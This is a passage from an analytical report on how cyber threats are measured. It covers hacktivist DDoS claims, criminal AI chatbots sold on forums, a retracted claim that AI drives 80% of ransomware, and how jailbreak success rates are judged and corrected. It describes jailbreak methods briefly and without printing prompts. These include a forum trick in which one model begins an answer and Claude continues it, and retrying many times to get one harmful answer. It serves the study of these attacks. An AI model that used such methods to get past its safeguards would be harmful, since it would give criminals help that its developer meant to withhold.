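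Later in 2022 the group recruited volunteers to run a new tool called DDoSia. Avast's *Beware of DDosia, a botnet created to facilitate DDoS attacks* counts 190 successes in roughly 1,400 attempts between August and November, a success rate of about 13%. The rate rose in November, probably because the group was attacking several addresses belonging to the same website, so one outage could count as several successes.

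Yilmaz, Cetin and colleagues (2024) got a much higher figure in *Assessing the Silent Frontlines* by testing the websites themselves. They monitored 633 targets that Cyber Army of Russia Reborn had posted for its followers, trying to load each one about every 15 minutes for at least two weeks. By their count, 36% were completely shut down, 63% were affected to some degree, and 1% were unaffected.

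These results probably overstate the damage. A target seems to count as completely shut down only if it never loaded during the whole period, and few attacks last that long. Avast found that most of NoName057(16)'s lasted hours or, at most, a few days. Some targets may have been unreachable before anyone attacked them, and the researchers had no earlier measurements to check. About 41% of the pro-Russian group's targets were bare numerical addresses, which often don't lead to a working web page even when they aren't under attack. On the pro-Ukrainian lists in the same study, 21% of the targets were bare addresses and 25% were completely shut down, so the mix of addresses may explain part of the difference between the two sides. The researchers also had no working test server in Ukraine, so a Ukrainian site that had blocked foreign visitors to protect itself would have looked offline to them.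 The "affected" group includes any site that failed even briefly in two weeks. Half of the pro-Russian group's targets were available at least 79% of the time.

Boutemeur and colleagues found a success rate of about 1.5% for the two most disruptive of the five busiest groups, counting only attacks whose effect somebody had confirmed. NoName057(16) made 63% of the five groups' claims but caused almost no confirmed outages. This method undercounts successful attacks, because few website owners announce that they were offline for 16 minutes.

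| Measurement | Attacks counted | Test of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Digital, June to August 2022 | Orders to NoName057(16)'s botnet | Mostly the group's own posts | about 40% |
| Avast, August to November 2022 | Attempts with DDoSia | Avast's count of successes | about 13% |
| Yilmaz and colleagues, 2022–23 | Targets posted by Cyber Army of Russia Reborn | Site completely shut down | 36% |
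| Boutemeur and colleagues, 2024–25 | Attacks by the two most disruptive of the busiest groups | Explicitly confirmed slowdown or outage | about 1.5% |

Averaging these rates or reading them as a decline over time would be a mistake, because they cover different groups and different lists. None of them measures the share of claimed successes that were real. To measure that, someone would have to test each site at the time of the claimed attack, from inside and outside the country, and compare the results with those from ordinary days.

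The attackers may want attention more than an outage, and a failed attack that makes the news can get them that attention as well as a successful one. After NoName057(16) attacked Swiss websites in June 2023, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found no permanent damage and concluded that the group mainly wanted attention from the media, the public and politicians.

### Volunteers on the other side

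Supporters of Ukraine have made similar claims. The IT Army of Ukraine, a volunteer group formed at the Ukrainian government's call, posted Russian targets on Telegram and ran a dashboard on which its members appeared to have taken many of them down. Vu, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Getting Bored of Cyberwar*, compared 3,845 of these targets with their own records of attacks. Only 59 targets, or 1.5%, matched a website that someone had defaced (replaced with a message of their own), and none of those matches fell on the day the group posted the target. Floods of traffic were more common, hitting 31% of the 2,291 IP addresses on the lists at some point.

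The 31% also came from honeypots, but these imitate badly configured servers that attackers use to bounce traffic at a victim, and they record who the victim is. They miss floods that attackers send directly, so the true share could be higher. *The Age of DDoScovery* (2024) compares four academic systems for observing floods and finds that only 0.55% of all the targets appeared in all four, so a claimed attack that is missing from one dataset may well have happened. A match doesn't prove that the IT Army was responsible, since other people were also attacking Russian sites.

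Defacers also show off their work by submitting it to online archives. Vu and colleagues judged 13% of 317,049 such reports to be invalid or impossible to decide. The rate was below 5% in each of the three archives that check submissions automatically, and 29% in one that doesn't. Simple checks seem to keep out many false claims, although the archives may also attract different people.

Many of the genuine defacements had little to do with the war. Of 5,899 attacks on Russian and Ukrainian sites, fewer than 7% left a message supporting either side, while 46% were for amusement or reputation. One defacer apologised to Zelensky for hacking a Ukrainian site and wished him well. Most participants lost interest within weeks. *Yet Another Diminishing Spark* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2025), a follow-up on the war in Gaza, found another brief surge, with only around five people still defacing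 Israeli sites after three weeks. Most victims were businesses, and hardly any were prominent. In both wars, projecting the first week's attacks forward would have predicted a much longer campaign.

### Attacks that nobody announces

Hacktivists also don't announce many of their attacks. In early 2025, during a campaign against Italy that involved NoName057(16), the network-security company NETSCOUT observed about 7,000 separate floods against around 130 hosts. Resing and Vitale report in *Italy in the Crosshairs* that the groups publicly claimed far fewer, and that they announced attacks on public bodies more often than attacks on companies. One claim can cover many floods against the same host, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but the Telegram posts clearly understated the activity. The posts were also a poor guide to the campaign's importance. It had no clear effect on the national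 trend in such attacks, and its targets included a maker of snow guns, apparently because the hackers were looking for arms manufacturers.

Italy's cybersecurity agency, ACN, counts events separately from incidents with a confirmed impact. Its *Operational Summary Luglio 2026* (2026) records 305 events in July, 28% fewer than in June. Events fell mainly because there were no hacktivist flooding campaigns and IT suppliers had fewer problems. Incidents with a confirmed impact rose from 182 to 188.

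## Criminal AI tools, and estimates of how much ransomware uses AI

Unlike hacktivists, who mostly want attention, people who sell hacking tools want customers. Since 2023, many of them have advertised AI chatbots such as WormGPT, FraudGPT and DarkGPT, which supposedly help with crimes that ChatGPT refuses to discuss. Journalists and security companies have given these products a lot of publicity.

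### What the sellers had

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) reproduces a forum advert from early 2023 for a ChatGPT alternative that would help with anything illegal. The advert lists features such as fast replies, unlimited characters and saving results to a text file. The list could describe any chatbot, apart from the line "Blackhat allowed" (black-hat hackers are the criminal kind).

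In 2024, people who said they had developed a much-reported criminal chatbot admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". They wrote that anyone could get the same results with a well-known jailbreak or with GPT-J 6B, the small, freely downloadable language model they said they were using. Their account is a little confused, because GPT-J isn't ChatGPT. They also had a reason to play the product down, since they were complaining that press coverage was hurting them.

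Outside tests support claims that criminal AI tools work. Hughes and colleagues summarise a study in which Lin and others got access to such services in 2023 and found that they could write basic exploit code, phishing emails and fake websites. The 212 services examined relied on only eight back ends, so measuring the threat by counting products would have overstated its variety by a factor of more than 25.

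In 2026 Google found that Xanthorox, the subscription service whose output often contains serious errors according to CSIS, ran on commercial models. A seller who repackages someone else's model is overclaiming skill, but the buyer may still get much of that model's capability. GPT-J was weak even in 2023, so a criminal version of it was worth very little, but a service that reliably got a leading 2026 model to drop its refusals would be worth a lot more. However, the company that runs the model can cut off such a service by closing its account, while criminals who have downloaded a model can keep using it.

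### Customer reviews

*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) analysed 163 conversations on 21 cybercrime forums from January to July 2025. Fifty of the conversations mentioned a total of 27 criminal AI products. WormGPT came up in 13 conversations and FraudGPT in nine, while 21 of the products, including Xanthorox, came up only once or twice.

The forum members were skeptical of criminal AI tools. One advised others to avoid "scams" like FraudGPT and WormGPT, adding that WormGPT had once existed but had only passed questions on to ChatGPT with a jailbreak attached. Another had read about GhostGPT everywhere in the news and asked whether it existed. When someone announced Nytheon AI, supposedly a model with 80 billion parameters, a reader compared the post to "an AI-generated press release for vaporware" and noted that the site seemed to be down.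 Another member pointed out that the maker of an automated scam-call tool could have built in a way to collect the stolen passwords first.

Customers' complaints are better evidence than sellers' claims, although a rival can also write a bad review. Adverts mainly show what sellers think buyers want, which wasn't always AI. In April 2025, someone selling a networking tool boasted that its code was not AI-generated. Hughes and colleagues found other sellers who presented fairly trivial programs as the work of AI.

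### Reading the forums

Hughes and colleagues, whose Cambridge-led study first appeared in March 2026, searched a much larger collection, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's CrimeBB archive. It holds more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels, going back over 15 years. Their search for words such as "LLM", "Claude", "prompt" and "model" returned 808,526 threads. They dropped those that began before November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, which left 97,895 threads, the latest from December 2025.

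Two researchers read 3,203 of them. They drew 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 across the topics a statistical model had identified. A language model selected the remaining 2,603 because they seemed to be about "vibe coding" (describing a program to an AI and letting it write the code) or hacking by the same method. One researcher read more than 20,000 additional discussions.

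The threads the language model chose were longer and looked more relevant, but Hughes and colleagues warn that on their own they would have given a "wholly misleading" picture. They made a small topic look like the main one and left out far more common uses of AI. An analyst who searches forums for AI-written malware will find some, and can easily conclude that writing malware is the main way criminals use AI.

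The language model also sorted the threads it had selected into categories, and put 106 under "overcoming barriers", meaning that AI had helped someone do something they couldn't do before. When the researchers read the threads, they found that almost every such label was wrong, and they didn't use the categories. Without that check, a threat report could have presented the 106 threads as a striking statistic.

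### What users said worked

Many of the successes were mundane. One forum member had tried ten scripts for downloading and sorting email before asking ChatGPT, which wrote one that worked the first time. Most of the positive stories about coding were about people's day jobs or hobbies. Experienced programmers said AI saved them time, while beginners often couldn't tell which part of the code was broken or how to ask the AI to fix it.

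Criminals got more out of AI in businesses that already depended on volume, such as filling websites with text to earn advertising money, running social media bots and romance scams. One person described replying to victims with a cloned voice and, in special cases, a live deepfake video call. Another sold fake nude pictures of real women at $1 each. Much of this still took a lot of manual work. One method for selling AI-written e-books involved copying each chapter into a document and editing it by hand.

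Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new vulnerability, or to make malware meaningfully better or harder to detect. One forum member posted instructions for using the Chinese model DeepSeek to get malicious code past Windows Defender. Another mocked the poster's skill, replying that a threat analyst facing such programmers would need to work only an hour a day.

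These are all self-reports, and people judge their own productivity badly. Hughes and colleagues cite an experiment from early 2025 in which software developers expected AI to speed them up but took 19% longer with it. A hacker who claims to save hours may be making the same mistake rather than lying. Self-reports could also understate how much AI helps, since some forum members look down on AI out of pride in their craft.

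### Do chatbots teach people to hack?

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the role of jailbroken models in teaching people to hack is overstated. Beginners can already download ready-made attack scripts, so being unable to code seldom stops them. They also come to the forums for company and status, which a chatbot doesn't provide. Long discussions of criminal chatbots were mostly speculation and fun, and hardly anybody described learning a usable skill from one.

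This is convincing about people who use forums. But someone who learned to hack alone with a chatbot would have less reason to join one, so a study of forums is likely to miss the people who would contradict it. Some experienced criminals do worry about beginners. One French-speaking forum member quoted by Dupont and colleagues called AI a huge time saver and found it frightening that people who could barely code had the same tools.

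The conclusion also relies on an argument from silence. Hughes and colleagues reason that if AI had made criminals much more capable, someone would be selling guides and tools based on it, as happened with earlier criminal techniques. This argument works well for tools made specially for crime, but less well for mainstream AI, because anyone can subscribe to it without a criminal supplier. When forum members asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces, others generally told them to use the AI companies' own agents.

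There is a lively trade in mainstream AI accounts. Dupont and colleagues quote an offer of Google's top subscription, normally $250 a month, for $80. Buyers wouldn't pay if they found the models useless, though many may want the accounts for ordinary work.

### When the data end

Dupont and colleagues studied conversations up to July 2025 and describe criminal use of AI at that point as experimental curiosity. The main sample in the Cambridge-led study ends in December 2025. AI agents improved quickly after that, so Hughes and colleagues added posts up to 10 July 2026 and read 575 more threads.

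They found that members had begun to use Claude, Anthropic's model, for coding on a large scale, much as legitimate programmers had. Members still used it mostly for general programming, and newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. A typical post announced a finished AI-assisted project and then said, with regret, that nobody would pay for it. Jailbreaks had become more elaborate. In one, the user let a weaker Google model begin an answer, interrupted it and had Claude continue from there. More people were also selling fake access to Claude. The few discussions of agents were mostly about dull administrative work.

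Hughes and colleagues are confident that, up to mid-2026, there is no empirical evidence that generative AI has caused major structural disruption to the hacking side of cybercrime. This is a strong claim to base on forums that anyone can join. They acknowledge that such forums reveal little about closed groups and larger criminal organisations, and that some of the conversation may have moved to Discord and Telegram. Attackers' own logs, which don't depend on what people chose to post, give a different view of what AI can do in a break-in.

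Dupont and colleagues partly fill the gap, because their sample includes XSS and Exploit, forums that vet newcomers or admit them by invitation. Even there, participants have reasons to keep effective methods to themselves. Security analysts also pose as criminals and have to post regularly to stay convincing, so some of the opinions probably come from them.

The same study recommends that police flood the forums with bogus AI products and plant stories about AI tools exposing the criminals who use them. That might well slow adoption, but it would also make the forums less reliable as a source, because researchers couldn't tell how many of the bad reviews the police had written.

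### The 80.83% figure

In April 2025, two researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management and two employees of the company Safe Security published *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). The paper attributed 80.83% of the ransomware events recorded in 2024 to "threat actors utilizing AI".

The paper calculates the percentage by labeling eight groups as AI-enabled and counting all their attacks, 2,272 of 2,811 events, without looking for AI in each one. If one LockBit affiliate had once asked ChatGPT to correct the English in a ransom note, this method would count all 815 of LockBit's attacks. The paper's footnotes cite the following sources for the labels.

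| Group | Events in 2024 | Source given for the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | CISA advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | CISA advisory |
| Akira | 314 | Web page on attacks expected in 2025 |
| ALPHV/BlackCat | 189 | CISA advisory |
| BlackBasta | 155 | CISA advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Security company's account of detecting the group |
| DragonForce | 84 | Security company's page on one attack |
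| FunkSec | 74 | Check Point Research article on the group's use of AI |

*Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025) reports that none of the CISA advisories mentions AI. The four groups with CISA footnotes account for 1,707 of the 2,272 events, so three quarters of the total is based on documents that don't support it. The label for Akira is based on a forecast for the following year. FunkSec has the most relevant source, but its 74 attacks are 2.6% of the 2,811 attacks.

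The total is also odd, because 2,811 is exactly the number of 2024 events that another table in the paper gives for ten "AI-associated" groups (these eight plus Play and Medusa). The paper therefore appears to have divided the attacks of eight groups by the attacks of ten, leaving out all other groups. It counts Play and Medusa as AI-associated in one table and as groups without AI in the other. If it had counted them as AI users in both, the result would have been 100%.

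Comparitech's figures imply about 5,600 claimed attacks worldwide in 2024. The eight groups' 2,272 events would be roughly 40% of that total, even if all eight labels were correct. Most of these events are presumably also leak-site claims, which have the weaknesses that 0APT exposed.

### From "actors using AI" to "powered by AI"

The wording grew stronger within the paper itself. "Threat actors utilizing AI" describes groups, but the title refers to "AI-Driven" attacks, and the executive summary states that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks. In September 2025, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) said that AI had "powered" more than 2,272 attacks and described AI agents that run ransomware campaigns by themselves, although nobody had counted any attacks of that kind.

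Security researchers noticed the paper in October. Kevin Beaumont called it "absolutely ridiculous" and objected to its claim that REvil, an older ransomware group, had used AI to set its ransom demands. The paper also presents WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered, although both spread in 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, Marcus Hutchins, who found the switch that stopped WannaCry, mocked the paper's methods. By 31 October, MIT had taken the paper offline. MIT wrote on its website that the paper was "being updated based on some recent reviews", according to Magonia's *A.I. Cybersecurity Tool Marketing*.

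The exaggerated claim that 80% of ransomware attacks used AI came from defenders with a commercial interest, as with the Pravda network, and not from any ransomware group. Safe Security sells an AI-based product for managing cyber risk, and the paper advises companies to adopt AI for that purpose. Companies also pay to take part in the MIT programme that published the paper. These interests don't make the number wrong, but they were good reasons to check the footnotes.

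The critics went too far in the other direction. *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont as saying that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing", because incident responders keep finding the same old causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. These findings are good evidence of how attackers get in, but not of whether AI helped, since a criminal with a stolen password can also have a chatbot write the script that tries it on 500 companies.

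Much of the disagreement is about what "using AI" means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals carry out 100 ransomware attacks in a month. In 80, someone in the group uses a chatbot for something, though not necessarily for the attack. AI contributes to 50 of the attacks, perhaps by translating an email. Ten would have failed or taken much longer without AI, and in two an AI agent carries out most of the break-in. A company that reported AI involvement in 80% of attacks and a sceptic who said AI ran 2% of them would both be telling the truth. The ten attacks that AI made possible or much faster matter most for a threat assessment because they show what AI has changed, but they are the hardest to count.

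### What victims can see

In October 2026 CBS News reported a survey by the security company Semperis in which 84% of the victims surveyed said the attacks on them had used AI. Asking victims about their own attacks is better than labelling whole groups, because a victim knows that an attack took place and has no ransomware operation to promote.

But victims can see only some uses of AI. An employee can report that a caller sounded exactly like the finance director, and an investigator may find a script containing instructions to a language model. Victims can't see whether the attackers used a chatbot to choose the target, debug their encryption program or work out how large a ransom the company could afford. They have to infer these uses, usually from how polished or fast the attack was. Criminals were already writing good English and automating their attacks before 2022, so neither polish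 nor speed is a reliable sign of AI.

Victims also have a motive to blame AI. An AI attack is less embarrassing for a security manager to explain to the board, insurers and customers than a password that nobody had changed for years.

A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the true share of attacks that involved AI, and *f* the share of the other attacks in which victims wrongly think they see it. If victims never miss real AI use, the share who report it is

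*p* + *f*(1 − *p*).

A result of 84% means that *p* is 84% if victims always judge correctly whether an attack used AI. If they also suspect AI in 60% of the attacks that didn't use it, *p* is only 60%. If they suspect it in 80% of those attacks, *p* drops to 20%. *p* could also be higher than 84%, because victims miss some real cases. If they missed one in ten and never suspected AI wrongly, *p* would be about 93%. Survey results can't show which of these possibilities is right without a set of attacks in which investigators have independently established whether the criminals used AI.

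Surveys of people who weren't attacked are even weaker evidence. Gooding describes one sponsored by the security company CrowdStrike, in which 38% of security chiefs named AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern. This measures their worry in 2025, which may have come partly from reports like the one from MIT.

### "We are too busy currently"

In autumn 2026 a ransomware crew seemed to supply evidence of its own when it told an American company that was trying to pay a ransom, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently." Guy Segal, who heads the Israeli incident response company Sygnia, described the exchange to Reuters, whose report appears in Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026).

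A criminal gains from appearing busy, because it suggests that other victims are paying, that the crew is in no hurry and that haggling would be pointless. Here the victim had already agreed to pay, which left less to bargain over, although a delay can still make it easier to demand more. Making the victim wait is also risky for the crew, since the company might restore its files or go to the police, and that risk makes the message a little more credible than an ordinary boast. But the crew may have had another reason to stall, such as a decryption tool that didn't work or a quarrel over how to split the money.

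The message may have been honest, but it doesn't mention AI. It reached the public through the victim, Segal and Reuters. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* then presented this one crew's excuse as a fact about hackers in general, with a headline saying they were launching so many AI-based attacks that they had no time to collect the ransoms.

Reuters surveyed 16 incident-response, technology and insurance companies about October 2026, and most reported large increases. Because these figures come from victims asking for help, they are better evidence of attack volume than leak-site counts, which criminals can inflate by adding names.

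| Company | What it counted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Calls from regular customers | About five times as many |
| Wiz | Requests to investigate suspected breaches | About three times as many |
| Sygnia | Attacks | About three times as many as in October 2025 |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than double its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents | +72% on a year earlier |
| LevelBlue | Incidents | +60% on a year earlier |
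| Rapid7 | Incidents | +41% on a year earlier |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | +27% on a year earlier |
| Sophos, Huntress | Incidents | Flat on a year earlier |

Something clearly happened, but its size is uncertain. Calls and requests rose more than most of the incident counts. One reason may be that companies can only handle as many incidents as their staff have time for, in which case the incident counts are too low. Another may be that some victims call more than one company. On 29 October alone, Sygnia turned away as many victims as in the first half of the year, and those victims presumably phoned somebody else. If 100 victims each call one company in a normal month, and 150 each have to call two in October, requests triple from 100 to 300 while the number of victims grows by half.

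The rise may also be concentrated in less serious attacks. Rapid7's count of severe incidents stayed level, and Christiaan Beek, a vice president there, was wary of the idea that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. Sophos handled no more incidents than a year earlier but billed 23% more hours, so its cases seem to have taken more work.

None of the 16 companies' counts separates attacks that used AI from attacks that didn't. Claims Journal cites experts who blame publicly available AI agents, and a link is plausible given how quickly those agents had improved. The timing alone doesn't prove one, because October was unusual in other ways. Hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which would have worried security managers. On 21 October, European governments took websites offline after researchers, rather than criminals, used AI to find old flaws in the programming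 language PHP. Some of the month's calls probably came from companies that had no sign of a break-in but had read the news and wanted someone to check their systems.

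## Jailbreak success rates: reported and remeasured

Some of the criminal chatbots sold on forums were ordinary models with a jailbreak attached, so they were about as useful as the jailbreak. A jailbreak is an input meant to make an AI model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. People who devise jailbreaks, many of them academics with no wish to harm anyone, usually measure them by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a chosen judge counts as successful. Many papers report rates close to 100%. Souly, Lu and colleagues thought substantial exaggeration was perhaps more common than not (*A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, 2024).

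### Requests, responses, a judge and a count

Researchers start with a list of requests that a model should refuse, typically 50 to 500. They apply the jailbreak to each request, send the result to the model and save the response. A judge then labels each response a success or a failure. The judge is usually a program, because people are slow and expensive. It may search for refusal phrases like "I cannot help", or it may be a language model with written instructions. The success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of requests.

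Each of these steps can push the rate up. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 supposedly forbidden requests that Chu and others used to compare jailbreaks. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Without any jailbreak, the models complied with 31% to 52% of the requests. Chu and others also reported that jailbreaks got OpenAI's models to break the company's ban on political activities more than 80% of the time. Of the ten requests in that category, Chouldechova and colleagues found that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. Other lists include requests for information that a model presumably doesn't have, such as classified information about nuclear weapons, so any "successful" answer would be made up.

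Success rates can also mislead because researchers usually count requests rather than attempts. Suppose a jailbreak is tried ten times on each of 50 requests, and works once on 40 of them and never on the other 10. A paper would normally report a success rate of 80%, although only 40 of the 500 attempts, or 8%, succeeded.

### Answers that neither refuse nor help

Yong and others reported a 43% jailbreak success rate against GPT-4 and printed the beginning of an alarming answer. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result and found that GPT-4's full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent and contained nothing that anyone could have acted on.

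A judge that searches for refusal phrases counts every response without one as a successful jailbreak, including gibberish, a repetition of the question and a wrong answer. Someone who wants to break into a website needs code that runs, so broken code is no more useful to them than a refusal.

StrongREJECT, the benchmark that Souly and colleagues built, has 313 requests and a judge that tries to measure usefulness. A refusal scores zero. For any other response, a language model rates how specific and how convincing it is, and the program rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1:

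score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A specific, convincing answer can still be wrong. To make answers easy to check, Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well in under an hour. An attacker could therefore have found the answers without AI, so a perfect score is not evidence of uplift.

To test the judges, the researchers had five people rate each of 1,361 responses, which came from four models and 17 jailbreaks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the keyword search scored responses 0.48 higher than the human raters on average. Four judges that used language models were 0.15 to 0.35 too high, while OpenAI's moderation tool was 0.16 too low. StrongREJECT's own judge was only 0.01 too high. The researchers were evaluating their own judge, but HarmBench, a classifier from another team, did almost as well. The keyword search also ranked the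 jailbreaks poorly. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking correlated negatively with the human raters' ranking (a rank correlation of −0.39).

Souly and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks make a model less capable. They tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests without a jailbreak. A jailbreak can't make Dolphin more willing, so a drop in its score must reflect worse answers. The jailbreaks that drew the fewest refusals from ordinary models tended to lower Dolphin's scores the most. The same jailbreaks also tended to lower GPT-4o's scores on 171 harmless multiple-choice questions.

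The researchers counted refusals in this experiment with a keyword search, which counts garbled answers as compliance. Some of the pattern may therefore come from jailbreaks that merely confuse a model. A few jailbreaks worked well, and the best averaged above 0.7 on all three safety-trained models in the main test, but most scored far lower than their inventors had reported.

### From 96.0% to 2.7%

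Two studies from autumn 2026 show how much jailbreak success rates still depend on how responses are judged. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models (models that anyone can download): Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. They sent each model the same 50 requests, for 150 cases per attack, and judged the responses in three ways: with a keyword search, with a classifier trained on human preferences, and with a larger Qwen3 model following StrongREJECT's written instructions.

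| Test | Keyword search | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack family with the largest gap | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| Llama 2, plain requests, one try each | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2, plain requests, 100 tries each | 100% | 80% | 50% |

The attack family in the first row ranked first of the eight under the keyword search but last under the Qwen3 judge, which counted only 4 of the family's 150 cases as successes. When Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the final responses from Vicuna, they found that 31 just restated the request, neither refusing it nor helping with it.

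On another attack, the Qwen3 judge was more lenient than the classifier, with a success rate of 37.3% compared with zero. Disagreement between two judges doesn't show which is wrong, and nobody had checked this version of the Qwen3 judge against human labels. The 2.7% could therefore be too low, even though the judge was instructed to choose the higher score when in doubt.

Changing the number and arrangement of tries also reversed a ranking. On Vicuna, one attack had a success rate of 64% and another 32% when the first could collect up to 25 answers per request and the second only one. When the researchers limited both to five answers, the first attack's rate fell to 16% and the second's rose to 66%. They also cut the first attack's separate lines of search from five to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

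The study is small, and Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment to see how much the results vary by chance. The Qwen3 model that judged the results also guided the search in some attacks, which could favour those attacks. All three target models are far weaker than the leading models of 2026. The gap between 96.0% and 2.7% shows that a keyword search can be almost worthless for measuring the success of some attacks, but neither number is a good estimate of the success rate against a current commercial chatbot.

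### Six judges compared with people

In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) tested how well six common automatic judges agree with people, using two collections of responses that people had already labelled. JailbreakQR has 400 responses, including refusals. JailMeter-Eva has 330 responses and excludes refusals; people labelled 73 of the 330 as successful jailbreaks. Mu used the same general-purpose language model for the five judges that need one, so that differences in their results would come from the judging methods.

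A judge called JADES did best on both collections. It splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. Its verdicts matched human judgments on 92.3% of JailbreakQR and 95.2% of JailMeter-Eva, and it wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of failed attempts as successes. StrongREJECT came second, with 89.5% and 93.0% agreement. Judges that prompt a language model for a single overall verdict did worse.

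One of these, the judge from JailbreakBench, agreed with people on 85.5% of JailMeter-Eva. Going by Mu's other percentages, it labelled 85 responses as successes, 30 of which were really failures, and missed 18 real successes. It would have reported a success rate of 26% against a true rate of 22%, which is close only because many of the errors cancelled out.

Both collections are in English. The team that built each one had also proposed one of the six judges, so its ideas about success could have shaped both its labels and its judge. JADES came from the team behind JailbreakQR, but it also came first on the other team's collection, so favouritism is a less likely explanation. The judges shared a language model, so the results don't describe each one exactly as its makers released it.

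Mu's results seem hard to reconcile with *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a March 2026 audit that found automatic judges barely better than chance. The HarmBench classifier agreed with people on 88.3% of JailbreakQR, but in the audit its accuracy was as low as 45% on one set of responses.

Much of the difference probably comes from how the auditors chose the responses for people to label. They first ran an automatic judge over all the responses and kept only those it marked as harmful. This removed nearly all the obvious refusals, which any judge gets right. By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 of the remaining 6,642 responses as harmful. (The paper gives this as 78%, but the percentages for harmful and harmless responses appear to be swapped.) The auditors then balanced the set so that half the responses were harmful. Random guessing would be right half the time on this set.

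The audit shows that judges are poor at telling real successes from failures that look like successes, not that they get half of all responses wrong. This is still a serious weakness, because an attack that makes thousands of tries and keeps whatever a judge marks as a success will collect many such failures. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the auditors corrected for false successes. Adding more judges didn't solve the problem because they often gave the same wrong verdict, much as ransomware trackers can agree on a wrong total. The human labels don't show whether the answers were useful, because the auditors asked labellers whether the model had complied, not whether its answer was right.

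### Correcting for an imperfect judge

If researchers know how often a judge makes mistakes, they can correct the reported success rate without reading every response. They need the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of real successes it labels as successes, and its specificity, which is the share of real failures it labels as failures.

Let *t* be the true success rate, *r* the reported rate, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. The judge correctly passes a share *s* of the real successes, which contributes *st* to the reported rate. It also wrongly passes a share 1 − *c* of the failures, which contributes (1 − *c*)(1 − *t*). Together these give

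*r* = *st* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *t*).

Collecting the terms that contain *t* gives

*r* = *t*(*s* + *c* − 1) + 1 − *c*,

and solving for *t* gives

*t* = (*r* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that act as judges.

Suppose a paper reports a success rate of 60%, and its judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. The true rate is then

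(0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.65,

or about 46%. Out of 1,000 responses, about 462 are real successes, and the judge passes 439 of them. It also passes 161 of the 538 failures, which makes 600 in all. More than a quarter of the reported successes are failures.

This judge would report a 30% success rate for a jailbreak that never works. Errors of this kind inflate the measured success of weak jailbreaks most, and the overstatement shrinks as the true rate rises. Above a true rate of about 86%, the judge reports too low a rate because it mistakes more successes for failures than failures for successes.

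Researchers must estimate sensitivity and specificity from human-labelled responses, which adds uncertainty. If the figures in the example came from 100 real successes and 100 real failures, the method of Lee and colleagues would give a 95% confidence interval from about 38% to 54%, even with unlimited test responses.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor and *s* + *c* − 1 is therefore small. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.50, for example, that term is 0.10, so a change of one percentage point in the reported rate moves the corrected rate by ten points. Many of the judges in the coin-flip audit were about that bad on the responses it tested. For those judges, reading more responses is better than applying the correction.

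The judge's error rates also have to be measured on the same kind of responses it is scoring. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models with the same true success rate of 50%. The judge is right about 80% of each model's responses, but it mostly marks successes as failures for the first model and failures as successes for the second. The measured rates are therefore 46% and 60%, and the second model looks less safe although only the judge's mistakes differ. A paper that takes its error rates from someone else's benchmark can report wrong success rates for the same reason.

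### An attacker can try again

A corrected rate of a few percent may sound reassuring, but an attacker can ask again and may need only one good answer. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *K* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>.

With *p* at 1%, an attacker has a 1% chance with one try, about 60% with 90 tries and 98% with 392.

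Huang and others reported an 89% success rate for their jailbreak, against 31% for a well-known rival. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new method had 392 attempts at each request and the rival had one. The two rates measure different things, so they can't show which jailbreak is better.

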